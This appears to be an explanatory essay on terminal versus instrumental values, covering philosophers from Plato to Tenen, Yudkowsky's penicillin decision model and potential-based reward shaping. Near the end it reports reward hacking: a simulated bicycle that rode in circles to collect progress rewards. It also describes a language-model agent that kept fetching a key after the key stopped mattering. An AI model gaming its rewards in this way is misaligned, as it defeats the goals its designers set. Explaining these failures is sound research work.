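# Terminal and instrumental values, and whether an agent's values must be internal to it

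## What are terminal and instrumental values?

An instrumental value is something an agent values because it helps bring about something else, while a terminal value is valued for its own sake. An agent is anything that acts for ends, and in most examples it is a person. Philosophers have used the distinction since ancient Greece. In Plato's *Protagoras*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), Socrates argues that people who condemn the pleasures of food, drink and sex object only to the pain that follows and the later pleasures they miss, not to pleasure itself. Modern ethics still relies on the distinction. Consequentialists, for example, judge an action by its results, so they have to know which results count in their own right and which count only for what they lead to.

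The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone wants chocolate, and the supermarket a mile down the road has some. To drive there, he must get into his car. To get in, he must open the door, and he needs his keys to do that, so he puts them in his pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. He no longer has a reason to drive there, so he has no reason to get into the car or carry the keys. He takes them out of his pocket and orders a chocolate pizza.

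The keys, the car and the drive form a chain of values, in which the agent values each item for the sake of the next. If the shopper learns that the last step won't get him what he wants, every earlier step loses its value too. But losing his keys would not have made him want the chocolate any less, and the pizza makes sense only because he still wanted the chocolate after the plan failed.

Yudkowsky first defines an instrumental value as one that is desirable only if the agent expects certain consequences from it, and a terminal value as one that is desirable without any such condition. For example, a man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish to save her life does not depend on a prediction in this way, although English uses the word "want" for both.

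Yudkowsky finds a flaw in this. If saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the man would let her die, so his wish to save her seems to depend on consequences after all. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that he only ever cared about her life because he believed no black hole would follow. The glossary of the discussion forum LessWrong has a definition that handles this case better, which is that a preference is terminal when the agent does not derive it from beliefs about what comes later. The man does not derive his care for his sister from beliefs about the planet's safety. He cares about both, and a value can be terminal even if another outweighs it.

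*Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a student who works for good grades only to get a job. The job is terminal relative to the grades, but he presumably wants it for the salary, and the salary for other things. Strictly speaking, his terminal values are the things he wants for their own sake, which may not be the last things anyone mentions.

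The same thing can be both a terminal and an instrumental value. The usual example is health, which people want so that they can work, travel and look after their children, but which most would still want if none of that were at stake. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Intrinsic values* gives the similar example that students can value a teacher as a source of knowledge and also as a person, apart from anything she does for them. A rough test is to take away the further purposes, as the earthquake did, and see what the agent still cares about. Most people would still care about their health after this, but not about the car keys.

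### What people value and what is worth valuing

"Values" can mean the things a person cares about, or the things that are worth caring about. The University of Hong Kong page points out that money has no value once it stops being a means of getting something else, so a miser who treasures banknotes that no shop or bank will accept any longer values something worthless. Calling the notes worthless is a judgement about them, not about what he cares about, and he could agree with it and still treasure them. The same difference can arise with means. A patient who trusts a useless remedy values it instrumentally even though it has no effect.

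Some philosophers define a good thing as one that it is fitting to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known problem for this definition, in which an evil demon threatens to make you suffer severely unless you value him for his own sake. You have an excellent reason to value him, but he still isn't good. Defenders of the definition reply that the threat is the wrong kind of reason, because it makes valuing the demon useful without making him deserve it. However, they have found it hard to say in general which reasons are the right kind.

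Being good for someone is also different from being good. A villain's health is good for him, but one can still think it bad that he is healthy.

If A is good only because it leads to B, B only because it leads to C, and so on down to Z, then all the worth in the series belongs to Z. Someone who found a shorter route to Z would lose nothing by taking it, just as the shopper would lose nothing if he found a bar of chocolate in his kitchen cupboard. Adding the worth of the drive to the worth of the chocolate would count the same good twice.

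Writers on the Alignment Forum, in the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* and in much academic philosophy use some or all of "terminal", "final", "intrinsic" and "ultimate" interchangeably. Here, "terminal value" means something an agent values for its own sake, "final value" means the worth a thing has for its own sake, and "intrinsic value" means only the worth a thing has because of its internal properties. "Intrinsic" needs the most care because writers have used it in several senses. In *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, O'Neill (1992) found that writers on the environment used it for three kinds of value: value that is not instrumental, value that depends only on a thing's own nature, and value that exists whatever anyone thinks. He showed that they often switched between these meanings mid-argument.

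### Causes, parts and signs

A shopper values car keys because of what they help to cause. A thing can also be valued for the sake of something else in other ways, and *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen 2022) gives two examples. A baker values a cup of sugar for the sake of the cake it will be part of. A miner values a canary as a sign that the level of carbon monoxide is safe.

G. E. Moore distinguished a part from a means in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). A good whole may be unable to exist without one of its parts, and a good effect without its cause, so people describe the two relations in the same words. But only the part belongs to the good thing itself. For example, sugar is part of a cake, while the oven is a means to it, so the baker can get rid of the oven once the cake is done and still have the whole cake.

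A sign is different again, because it need not help bring about what it indicates. Favourable results from a medical test are welcome, but they do not make the patient healthy. Similarly, a miner who fitted his canary with an oxygen mask would protect the bird, but he would lose his warning of bad air without making the air any safer.

*Fitting-Attitude Analyses and the Relation Between Final and Intrinsic Value* (Dussault, 2014) reports Ben Bradley's definitions of three kinds of value. A thing has "instrumental" value through its causal relations, "contributory" value as part of a valuable whole, and "signatory" value because of what it signifies. The list is probably incomplete. Someone who lends his house to a struggling artist for a year has arguably done something good by giving him the opportunity, even if nothing comes of it.

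Philosophers differ on how broadly to use "instrumental". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, the word covers both what causes a good thing and what makes it up without causing it, because the difference is unimportant for many purposes. For example, the experience of pleasure might make up part of being happy. Tenen uses "instrumental" only for causal means and calls the broader category "non-final" valuing. His narrower usage is safer, since it would be strange to call a canary that indicates good air an instrument for producing it.

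Dussault adds that "instrumental" can describe either a thing's power to cause something else or the attitude that suits such a thing, which is valuing it for the sake of something else. Either can exist without the other. Rain that fills a reservoir overnight is useful even if nobody thinks about it, but it is not an instrumental value of anyone's until somebody does. Chains of values, in the sense used here, are made of attitudes, so a chain can include a step that does not work or omit one that does.

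### Three senses of "internal"

Whether an agent's values must be internal to it depends on what "internal" means, and the word has at least three meanings here.

"Internal" can mean that a value is the agent's own rather than alien to it. A woman whose parents raised her to despise idleness might still feel contempt for herself on a free afternoon, even though she thinks the contempt is foolish and wishes it would go away. Many people would say that this value is her parents' and that she is stuck with it.

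Or it can mean that valuing is an inner mental representation that prompts behaviour. Suppose a man gives money to the lifeboat service every month and has never asked himself why. Perhaps something in his mind represents rescue at sea as good and prompts him to give. Or perhaps his valuing is just the steady pattern of what he does, with no such representation behind it. Theories of valuing differ on this. Those Tenen surveys identify it with a kind of desire, a belief about reasons, or a disposition to treat certain considerations as reasons.

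The remaining sense is mind-dependence, the claim that a thing has value only because of someone's attitudes or someone's good. Thomas Hobbes thought that people's desires and aversions make things good or bad, and David Hume thought that people project their sentiments onto the things they call good. Someone rejects mind-dependence if they think a rain forest would still have value after the last human died, regardless of what anyone had ever felt about it and whether or not it did anyone any good.

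Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The woman's contempt for idleness seems as clear a case of an inner state as any, but it may still not be her own. If asked, the lifeboat donor might stand by his giving without reservation, which is a good reason to call the value his. That would be true even if valuing were only a pattern of behaviour, because his answer would be part of that pattern.

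Neither case shows whether idleness is bad or rescue good apart from what people feel about them. An attitude can be in someone's mind even if the value of its object doesn't depend on anyone's mind, just as a belief about a mountain is in the mind but the mountain is not. A follower of Hobbes, who thinks that desires make things good, would still have to decide whether a desire can do so when the person who has it disowns it.

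Even if all value comes from human beings, people can value other things for their own sake and not only as means to human ends. O'Neill argues that those who deny this confuse the source of value with its object. A subjectivist, who holds that value has its source in people's attitudes, can value an ecosystem for its own sake. She can even approve, today, of there being rain forests after humans are extinct. An objectivist, who denies that value depends on attitudes, may value much less for its own sake. W. D. Ross, for example, was an objectivist who believed that nothing in a universe without minds would be good in itself.

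## Is valuing something for its own sake the same as valuing it for what it is in itself?

Philosophers have traditionally used "for its own sake" and "in itself" to name a single kind of value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a woman would refuse to swap her grandmother's ring for an identical one. She seems to value the ring for its own sake, but she does so because it was her grandmother's, which nobody could find out by examining the ring. If that description is right, a person can value something for its own sake without valuing it for what it is in itself, though several philosophers think the description is wrong.

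### Moore's isolation test

Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties. Two things that are exactly alike must therefore have the same intrinsic value. Moore added that a thing cannot have intrinsic value in some circumstances and lack it in others. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) count a thing's relations to its own parts among its internal properties, so having four seats is an internal property of a car, but having once belonged to a president is not.

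Moore's test for intrinsic value, as Tenen describes it, is to imagine the thing "in absolute isolation", alone in a universe, and see whether it would still have value. The shopper's car keys fail, since there would be no car for them to start. Many people would say a pleasant experience passes. The ring fails, because it would never have had an owner.

This test is stricter than asking whether someone would still care about a thing if it served no further purpose. The woman might still want to keep the ring after learning that she will never wear it, sell it or show it to anyone. It would still have its history, but considering the ring in isolation removes its history as well as its uses.

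### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* that philosophers had confused two contrasts. One, between ends and means, is about how people value things. The other, between having value in itself and getting it from another source, is about where a thing's value comes from. The opposite of "intrinsic" is therefore "extrinsic", not "instrumental". The two contrasts allow four combinations, and Langton (2007) discusses examples of most of them in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*.

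| | It has its value in itself | It gets its value from another source |
|---|---|---|
| **People value it as an end** | A good will, on Kant's view | Happiness, on Kant's view |
| **People value it only as a means** | A person whom a schemer uses for his plans | Tools, money and chores |

For Kant, a good will is roughly the will to do what is right because it is right. He thought that everyone wants happiness as an end, but that it is good only in someone who has a good will, so a villain's happiness would have no worth, however much he valued it.

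Moore distinguished being good as an end from being good in itself, but he thought that everything good as an end has its goodness in itself, so he would have left the top right cell of the table empty. Korsgaard objects that if we treat the two contrasts as one, anything whose worth depends on its being pleasant becomes a mere means to pleasure. A song that nobody could enjoy might be worthless, but someone who loves a song does not usually think of it as a means to pleasant feelings.

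The table's rows concern attitudes, but its columns concern worth. Pakaluk (2007), in *Distinguished Distinctions*, suspects that this mismatch points to a deeper problem in Korsgaard's account and suggests defining both contrasts in terms of worth. Most of the later debate has framed the issue this way and has been about whether a thing can have final value without having intrinsic value.

Langton thinks the rows leave something out. Her character Rudolph values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He isn't using the ring for anything, so he doesn't value it as a means, but she thinks he doesn't value it as an end either. So for her, as for Tenen, valuing a thing as a means is only one way of valuing it for the sake of something else.

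Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that "another source" is also ambiguous. It can mean the features that make a thing good, or whatever makes those features matter. In chess, a move is legal because of the position on the board, but the position matters only because people adopted the rules. Similarly, people's desires might give a sunset its worth even if they desire it purely for its colours. The sunset's value would then come from people and still be intrinsic in Moore's sense, since it would depend only on what the sunset is like.

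This weakens Korsgaard's first argument. On her reading of Kant, happiness gets its value from being chosen by a person of good will, but that does not show happiness is good because of its external properties. Her later view, in *Natural History of the Good Selections* (2025), is that whatever is good must be good for someone. A counterexample to Moore must be worth valuing for its own sake because of its relation to other things.

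### The coat, the pen and the dress

In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker collects the three best-known examples to attack them. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. People who want one won't accept a plastic parka instead, even a warmer one, and they may list the coat with travel and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted, so they don't want it only for warmth. But nobody would care about coats if people never felt the cold, so the coat's worth cannot come from the coat alone.

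Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that people can reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of how it was once used, and that destroying it would make the world worse.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen use a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana as an example of something valued for its own sake. They expect critics to say that the dress is valued as a means of feeling connected to her. They reply that this wish may explain how people came to value the dress, but that someone who idolises Diana does not just find it useful. They make the same point about a wilderness that humans have never touched. People may value it even if they can never visit, so they cannot value it only as a means to contact with it.

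Family heirlooms are a more ordinary example. Guy Fletcher, as Tenen reports, thinks it reasonable to refuse to exchange an heirloom for something that would bring the same pleasure, comfort and memories. This refusal would be hard to understand if the heirloom were only a means to those things. According to the blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), mementos connect us to people we care about, and we value this connection in its own right. But then perhaps it is the connection that has final value, and the memento matters only as part of it.

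### Is it the object or a fact about it?

A follower of Moore can say that final value belongs to the state of affairs in which a dress that belonged to Diana exists, rather than to the dress. Her ownership is external to the dress but internal to that state of affairs, so the value would depend on internal properties and the example would no longer be a counterexample. The same goes for the woman's ring, if the good thing is that she still has something her grandmother wore.

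Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this reverses the order of explanation. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also find it hard to say which state of affairs is supposed to be the good one. It might be that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or only that nobody wilfully destroys it. Someone could want a museum to preserve the dress without believing that the world is better for containing it. They quote Elizabeth Anderson's example of a man who loves someone gravely ill and wishes her a quick death. He loves her without wishing that she go on existing.

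In their view, the state-of-affairs reply appeals mainly to people who think valuing is a kind of preferring. A person who prefers an apple to an orange really prefers having or eating the apple, so preferences seem to be about states of affairs. But people also admire, cherish and protect things, and these attitudes are directed at the things themselves.

Tucker defends the reply with two arguments in *From an Axiological Standpoint*. One is that only a state of affairs can be a goal, so only a state of affairs can be good as an end. He can aim to listen to Lucy or to learn from her, but Lucy herself cannot be his aim. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had already conceded this. They no longer call objects like the dress valuable "as an end", and claim only that such objects are not valuable for the sake of anything further.

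Tucker's other argument, for which he refers readers to Michael Zimmerman, is about double counting. Suppose Linus and Sally's friendship is good only if it makes them happy. Their happy friendship is then good as well, and anyone who counts both the friendship and the happy friendship has counted the same good twice. Tucker would count only the happy friendship, because it includes everything needed to explain why it is good. This is sensible when both things being counted are states of affairs. It is less persuasive when one of them is a person or an object, and Tucker allows that the argument may not be decisive there.

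Philosophers disagree about pleasure at someone else's suffering in much the same way as they disagree about souvenirs. Some say that the pleasure is good in itself and that only the larger whole, someone enjoying another's pain, is bad. Others say that the pleasure is itself bad because of what it is pleasure in. Tenen reports that Jonas Olson argues for the second view on the grounds that people condemn the person who enjoys the suffering.

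Kagan, like Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, concludes that intrinsic value has no special importance, because what matters is whether a thing is worth valuing for its own sake, whichever of its properties make it so. Tucker answers that people most need to compare lives, outcomes and whole worlds, rather than objects such as pens. Lives, outcomes and worlds are all made up of states of affairs, and he thinks the final value of a state of affairs is always intrinsic.

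### Does the pen only borrow its worth?

Monroe Beardsley gave the example of a rare stamp. The Post Office could destroy its value by printing millions more, without altering the stamp itself. Zimmerman asks why rarity should give the stamp final value when its usefulness for communication, which is just as external, does not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry, but reply that the same question arises about internal properties, since some make a thing valuable and others don't, and we could tell which only with a theory of what is good.

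Tucker's more general objection starts from his opponents' own idea that a thing has final value only if it does not owe its value to the value of something else. Kagan says that the pen is finally valuable because of its instrumental role. But it had instrumental value only because emancipation was good, so its value isn't final. The coat's value isn't final either, because it depends partly on the good of keeping warm. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that the dress is valuable just because Diana owned it, but Tucker replies that its value would change if she had been a villain.

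Tucker also considers the view that things with final value contribute directly to the value of the world. He uses Ben Bradley's account of indirect contribution, on which a thing contributes indirectly when we can fully explain its value by something else of value and how the two are related. He argues that, by this standard, the pen, the dress and the coat do not contribute directly either.

He concludes that all three have sentimental value, meaning they can stir people's feelings. Sentimental value is relative to a person, whereas final value, as he understands it, is not. He admits his argument does not clearly cover the untouched wilderness, whose value does not seem to come from the value of anything else.

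If final value has to be underived, Tucker is right about the pen. His opponents can reject that requirement, since something can be worth cherishing for its own sake because of something else that is good. In *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, Bradley offers another way to settle at least some of these disputes. He suggests that followers of Moore and of Kant may be using separate concepts that do not compete. Tucker agrees that people who idolise Diana value her dress as more than a means, but he holds that this does not make it an end, because there are other ways to value things. Whether he is right depends on what valuing something for its own sake involves.

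### Tenen's account of the two attitudes

Tenen looks for a difference between the two attitudes that does not rule out heirlooms, or anything else, from the start. One suggestion is that valuing a thing for the sake of something else is conditional, while valuing it for its own sake is not. But valuing an heirloom is conditional too, since the woman might stop caring about her ring if she learned that it had never been her grandmother's. A narrower suggestion is that the condition must be the thing's usefulness. Tenen's counterexample is a cyclist who values her bicycle for winning races but also admires the sleek design that makes it fast. In admiring it, she seems to value the bicycle for its own sake, even though her admiration depends on her belief that it works well.

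Emotion doesn't separate the two attitudes either. Gerald Gaus proposed that to value something for its own sake is to be disposed to feel positively towards it, while to value it purely as a means is to judge it useful. But people have feelings about mere tools. Tenen imagines someone who scowls at his newly repaired car and slams the hood when it breaks down, even though he can still get where he is going in the family's other car. Picking out a special emotion such as grief doesn't help. People may grieve for a lost heirloom and not for a lost tool, but they don't usually grieve when a pleasure ends, and pleasure is a standard example of something people value for its own sake.

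That leaves irreplaceability, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for valuing something for its own sake. Someone might value hearing a song on the radio for its own sake and be just as happy to hear it again a few minutes later. In another of Tenen's examples, Candace loses a ring that her partner's grandmother had given her partner. She cares about the ring only because her partner loves to hold it, but no other ring will do. This is a problem for Fletcher's argument about heirlooms, because Candace would also refuse to exchange the ring, even though she doesn't value it for its own sake.

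On Tenen's own account, to value a thing for the sake of something else is to be prone to want it to contribute to that other thing, and to take this desire as a reason to acquire it, protect it, repair it and so on. The thing can contribute as a cause or a part. He builds on T. M. Scanlon's and Samuel Scheffler's accounts of valuing, which also centre on reasons.

The account needs both the desire and the reason. A window shopper might love to wear an expensive coat and still see no reason to buy it, so she does not value it for the sake of wearing it. The word "prone" is needed because people rarely think about most of what they rely on. Someone who has never thought about his refrigerator's wiring still values the wiring, since he plans to keep using the refrigerator and would want to repair the wiring if he learned it was faulty.

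On Tenen's account, people value a thing for its own sake when at least some of their reasons for valuing it do not depend on wanting it to contribute to something else. A cyclist who looks after her bicycle only to win races values it for the sake of winning, but if she also looks after it simply because it is a fine piece of engineering, she values it for its own sake as well. Tenen does not require every chain of values to end in something valued for its own sake, and he tentatively allows chains that loop.

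A possible difficulty is that people want things from those they love. A man who wants to spend the evening with his wife, for example, wants her to contribute to a pleasant evening. Tenen replies by looking at why he wants this. He values her for the sake of his happiness if his only reason is that her company makes him happy, but for her own sake if part of his reason is simply that she is who she is.

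Tenen and Langton would disagree about Rudolph. Suppose he looks after his wedding ring because it is the ring from his wedding, not to remind himself of his vows or to please his wife. Langton says he values it for the sake of something else. On Tenen's account, he values it for its own sake because he does not want it to contribute to anything. They disagree because "for the sake of his marriage" can mean that his marriage is why the ring matters to him, or that he wants the ring to serve his marriage. Tenen's distinction fits the car keys better. The shopper would leave his keys at home if something else served his goal, but Rudolph has no such goal for the ring.

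On this account, the woman in the opening example can value her grandmother's ring for its own sake without valuing it for what it is in itself. Tenen leaves open whether the ring is worth valuing in that way.

The most debatable part of Tenen's account is that it requires a desire. Someone who has to put down a pet may not want to use the syringe, but uses it because she judges it best. If her judgement were enough, she would value the syringe as a means. Tenen's account seems to imply that she doesn't, which is odd, since the syringe is exactly what she needs. He answers that whether she has the desire depends on how one describes her action. Although she does not want to kill her pet, she wants to end its misery with as little pain as possible, and she wants the syringe for that.

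Tenen keeps the requirement because of the example of a student who judges that it would be best to spend the evening studying in the library. The student is going to a birthday party instead, and would do almost anything other than study even if the party were cancelled. Tenen thinks that this student does not value the library for the sake of studying for the exam, although the student may wish he did. If judging what is best were enough for valuing, the student would value the library in this way.

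But the answer about the syringe makes the library case less clear. The pet's owner wants the syringe when it is described by what it will achieve. The student presumably wants to pass, and the library could likewise be described as the place where he could make sure of passing. Tenen can insist that this student feels no pull towards the library under any description, and he accepts that someone who irrationally fails to want the means to an end does not value those means. But most people who skip the library for a party do feel some pull towards it, and on Tenen's account they can value both the library and the party.

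## How does the distinction work in a formal model of choice?

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when one isn't sure what will happen, separates what an agent wants from what it believes. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky uses a small model from decision theory to define the two kinds of value more exactly than he could in English.

### The penicillin case in numbers

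The model has four parts: actions, outcomes, a utility function and conditional probabilities. The man whose sister has pneumonia can give her penicillin or not, and she will either live or die. His utility function gives each outcome a number for how much he wants it, here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. The conditional probabilities are his estimates of how likely each outcome is after each action. He thinks she has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and 0.3 without it.

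To find the expected utility of an action A, he multiplies the utility of each outcome O by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

With penicillin this is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Without penicillin it is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. He picks the action with the higher number, so he gives her the drug.

In this model, a terminal value is a term in the utility function. Instrumental values don't appear in the calculation, because the man's utility function has no term for penicillin and his action leads directly to an outcome, with no event in between for him to value as a means.

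An outcome in the model is everything that happens, so in the black hole case the sister's recovery and the end of the Earth are parts of a single outcome. The man's utility function might add 1 for her survival and subtract 1,000 for the loss of the Earth. The total is terrible, but it is still 1 higher because she survives.

### Adding a step in between

Penicillin saves people by curing infections. Suppose the man thinks his sister has a 0.875 chance of a cure with the drug and a 0.125 chance without it. If the infection clears up, she is certain to live, and if it doesn't, she has a 0.2 chance.

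| | With penicillin | Without penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Cured, and lives | 0.875 × 1 = 0.875 | 0.125 × 1 = 0.125 |
| Not cured, but lives | 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025 | 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175 |
| Total chance of living | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The totals are the same as before, so he makes the same choice, but he can now calculate the cure's value. The cure raises her chance of living from 0.2 to 1, and her life has a utility of 1, so the cure is worth 0.8 to him. This value is instrumental because his utility function still has no entry for the cure. It accounts for penicillin's whole advantage, since penicillin raises the chance of a cure by 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.8 is 0.6, the difference between the totals of 0.9 and 0.3.

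Now suppose he learns that the hospital can keep most patients alive while the infection runs its course, so his sister would have a 0.9 chance of surviving even without a cure. The cure is now worth only 0.1, and the drug's advantage shrinks to 0.075. The utilities are still 1 and 0, so he cares about his sister as much as before, but he has much less reason to care about the cure. Two people with the same utilities can therefore choose differently if they disagree about the facts.

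*Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, warns that adding up instrumental values may count the same good twice, which can change a decision. Suppose a doctor offers a machine that would give the sister a 0.95 chance of living but do nothing for the infection. The machine is better than penicillin, by 0.95 to 0.9. But if the man also assigned a value of 0.8 to a cure, on top of the 1 for her life, penicillin would score 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the machine only 0.95 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 1.05. He would then choose penicillin, even though it gives her a lower chance of living.

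### Why instrumental value is a shortcut

The first version of the model led to the right choice without any instrumental values, but it would be impractical for complicated plans because the planner would have to treat every sequence of acts as a separate action. Ten options at each of ten moments already make ten billion sequences. As Yudkowsky says, people instead reject every plan that begins with shooting themselves in the foot, without examining each one.

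Instrumental values make the search manageable. If B tends to lead to C however B comes about, someone who wants C can look for a way to get B and forget about C for the moment. The shopper can look for his keys in order to get into his car, without thinking about chocolate.

But the shortcut works only while B leads to C. The shopper would not rip off his car door with a steam shovel, even though that would let him get inside. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details underneath. When it fails, the agent has to discard the stored value and recalculate the expected utility.

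In the penicillin case, the figure of 0.8 depends on the assumption that a cured patient is equally likely to live whatever cured her, that is, that P(lives | cured, A) is the same for every action A. A disinfectant that killed both the bacteria and the patient would break this assumption. Because it would be certain to end the infection, a man who went by the stored figure would prefer it to penicillin, even though its expected utility is 0.

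An agent can pursue a means without also valuing it as an end. Some people make the opposite mistake and think that the agent would otherwise neglect the means. Yudkowsky's example is the idea that a creature that cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it valued eating for its own sake. But people open car doors to get into their cars, without needing a terminal value for opening them. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to a robot that fetches coffee. The robot needn't fear death to avoid a truck, because it can't deliver the coffee if the truck destroys it. And if destroying itself were the best way to get the coffee delivered, it might do so more readily than a robot with a survival instinct.

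### Do people care only about their own states of mind?

Psychological egoists think everyone ultimately cares only about their own states of mind. On this view, a mother who helps her son really wants to believe that he is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. Yudkowsky imagines someone objecting that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which would not make her happy. The egoist answers that she would still be acting because the decision felt important to her.

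Yudkowsky replies that the egoist has confused utility, which belongs to outcomes, with expected utility, which belongs to actions. The egoist first claimed that the mother wants only outcomes in which her own mind is in a certain state, which is a claim about utility. His answer about the truck, that she did what she rated highest when she chose, is a claim about expected utility. Every agent in the model chooses the action it rates highest, including one that cares only about the son and one that cares only about chocolate, so the mother's doing so is no evidence for egoism.

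To choose, the mother has to imagine her son being alive, which is different from imagining herself believing that he is. The egoist's answer is tempting because her imagining is a mental state and it causes her act. But the outcome she wants is her son being alive, which is not a state of her mind.

The egoist's original claim has testable consequences. If the mother's utilities depended only on her own states of mind, she would be indifferent between a future in which her son is well and one in which he has died and she wrongly believes he is well. Many parents would presumably find the second future horrifying.

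The model is still compatible with egoism. A mother who expected unbearable grief might give her own death a utility of 0 and a life without her son a utility of −10. She would then push him clear of the truck and die, but only to spare herself the grief. Yudkowsky says only that an egoist would be unlikely to give up her life for someone else. He refutes the claim that every choice is selfish by definition, but we would need evidence about human motivation to tell whether people are in fact egoists.

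### What choices can reveal

Someone who watches the man give his sister penicillin can't tell that his utilities are 1 and 0. Utilities of 100 and 20 would lead to the same choice, by an expected utility of 92 to 44, because multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them never changes which action ranks highest. This hardly matters, since the size of the numbers has no meaning of its own. It matters more that the same behaviour can fit different accounts of what he values for its own sake.

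Suppose two colleagues take the better-paid job, work the same overtime and put their wages in a tin. One loves money for its own sake, and the other is saving for a boat. As long as more money now means more to spend later, they make the same choices. Then the government announces that the banknotes will be worthless after Friday and can't be exchanged. The saver rushes to spend his notes, while the miser keeps his in the tin. Their utility functions differed all along, but nothing they did before the announcement showed it.

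*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant tries to learn what she likes. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice fits both explanations, but offering her the healthier ice cream would help the assistant tell which is right.

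*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that broke a link of this kind. An agent run by a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, had to cross a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked its path, it reliably fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless but still systematically influenced what the agent did.

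The agent may not have valued the key for its own sake. Keys usually matter in games and puzzles, so it may have expected this one to matter too, and that expectation is a belief, not a value. To tell a terminal value from an instrumental one, we have to break the link between the object and what it is useful for, and the agent has to know that the link is broken. Otherwise, a saver who missed the government's announcement would look the same as the miser, because both would keep their banknotes.

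### The reward-shaping theorem

Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this problem in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The program moves between states by taking actions, and a policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

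When the reward comes only at the end, learning is slow, so programmers often add smaller rewards for progress. The agent may then collect these rewards without ever reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and gets 100 for reaching its goal. If the programmer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain points for ever by going back and forth. This problem occurred in practice in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal without punishing it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

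Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to add rewards without this danger. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. They proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the programmer chooses. They also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the rewards, can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment.

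The theorem holds because the added terms cancel. Over three steps, after discounting, they are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the sum is γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the first term tends to 0 as T goes to infinity, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The term is also 0 if the agent reaches a final state with a potential of 0. In both cases the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so this changes every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

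In the bicycle example, potentials that rise by 3 with each step towards the goal add 3 to the reward for a step forward and subtract 3 for a step back. A step forward followed by a step back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did originally.

The penicillin case shows how such rewards can guide an agent. The potential of each state is the sister's best available chance of living: 0.9 while she is ill and untreated, 1 once she is cured, 0.2 if the treatment has failed, and 0 once the episode has ended. Without shaping, the only reward is 1 if she lives. For simplicity, γ is 1.

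| What happens | Reward without shaping | Shaped reward after treatment | Shaped reward at the end | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cured, lives | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Not cured, lives | 1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Not cured, dies | 0 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Shaping lowers every total by 0.9. Penicillin now has an expected total of 0 and doing nothing has −0.6, so the gap between them is still 0.6. But the agent now learns how well it is doing as soon as the infection clears up or doesn't, before it sees whether the patient lives. Klassen points out that the best possible future reward from each state is an especially good potential, which here is the patient's chance of living.

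### Do the two agents have different terminal values?

The agent with the added rewards seems to value more things than the original agent, since it is rewarded for the cure itself. If every reward marks a terminal value, the two agents have different terminal values but the same best policy. The test that exposed the miser would not distinguish them either, because according to *Calculus on MDPs*, the theorem holds for any probabilities of moving between states. Even if the cure no longer helped anyone survive, the two agents would still share the same best policy.

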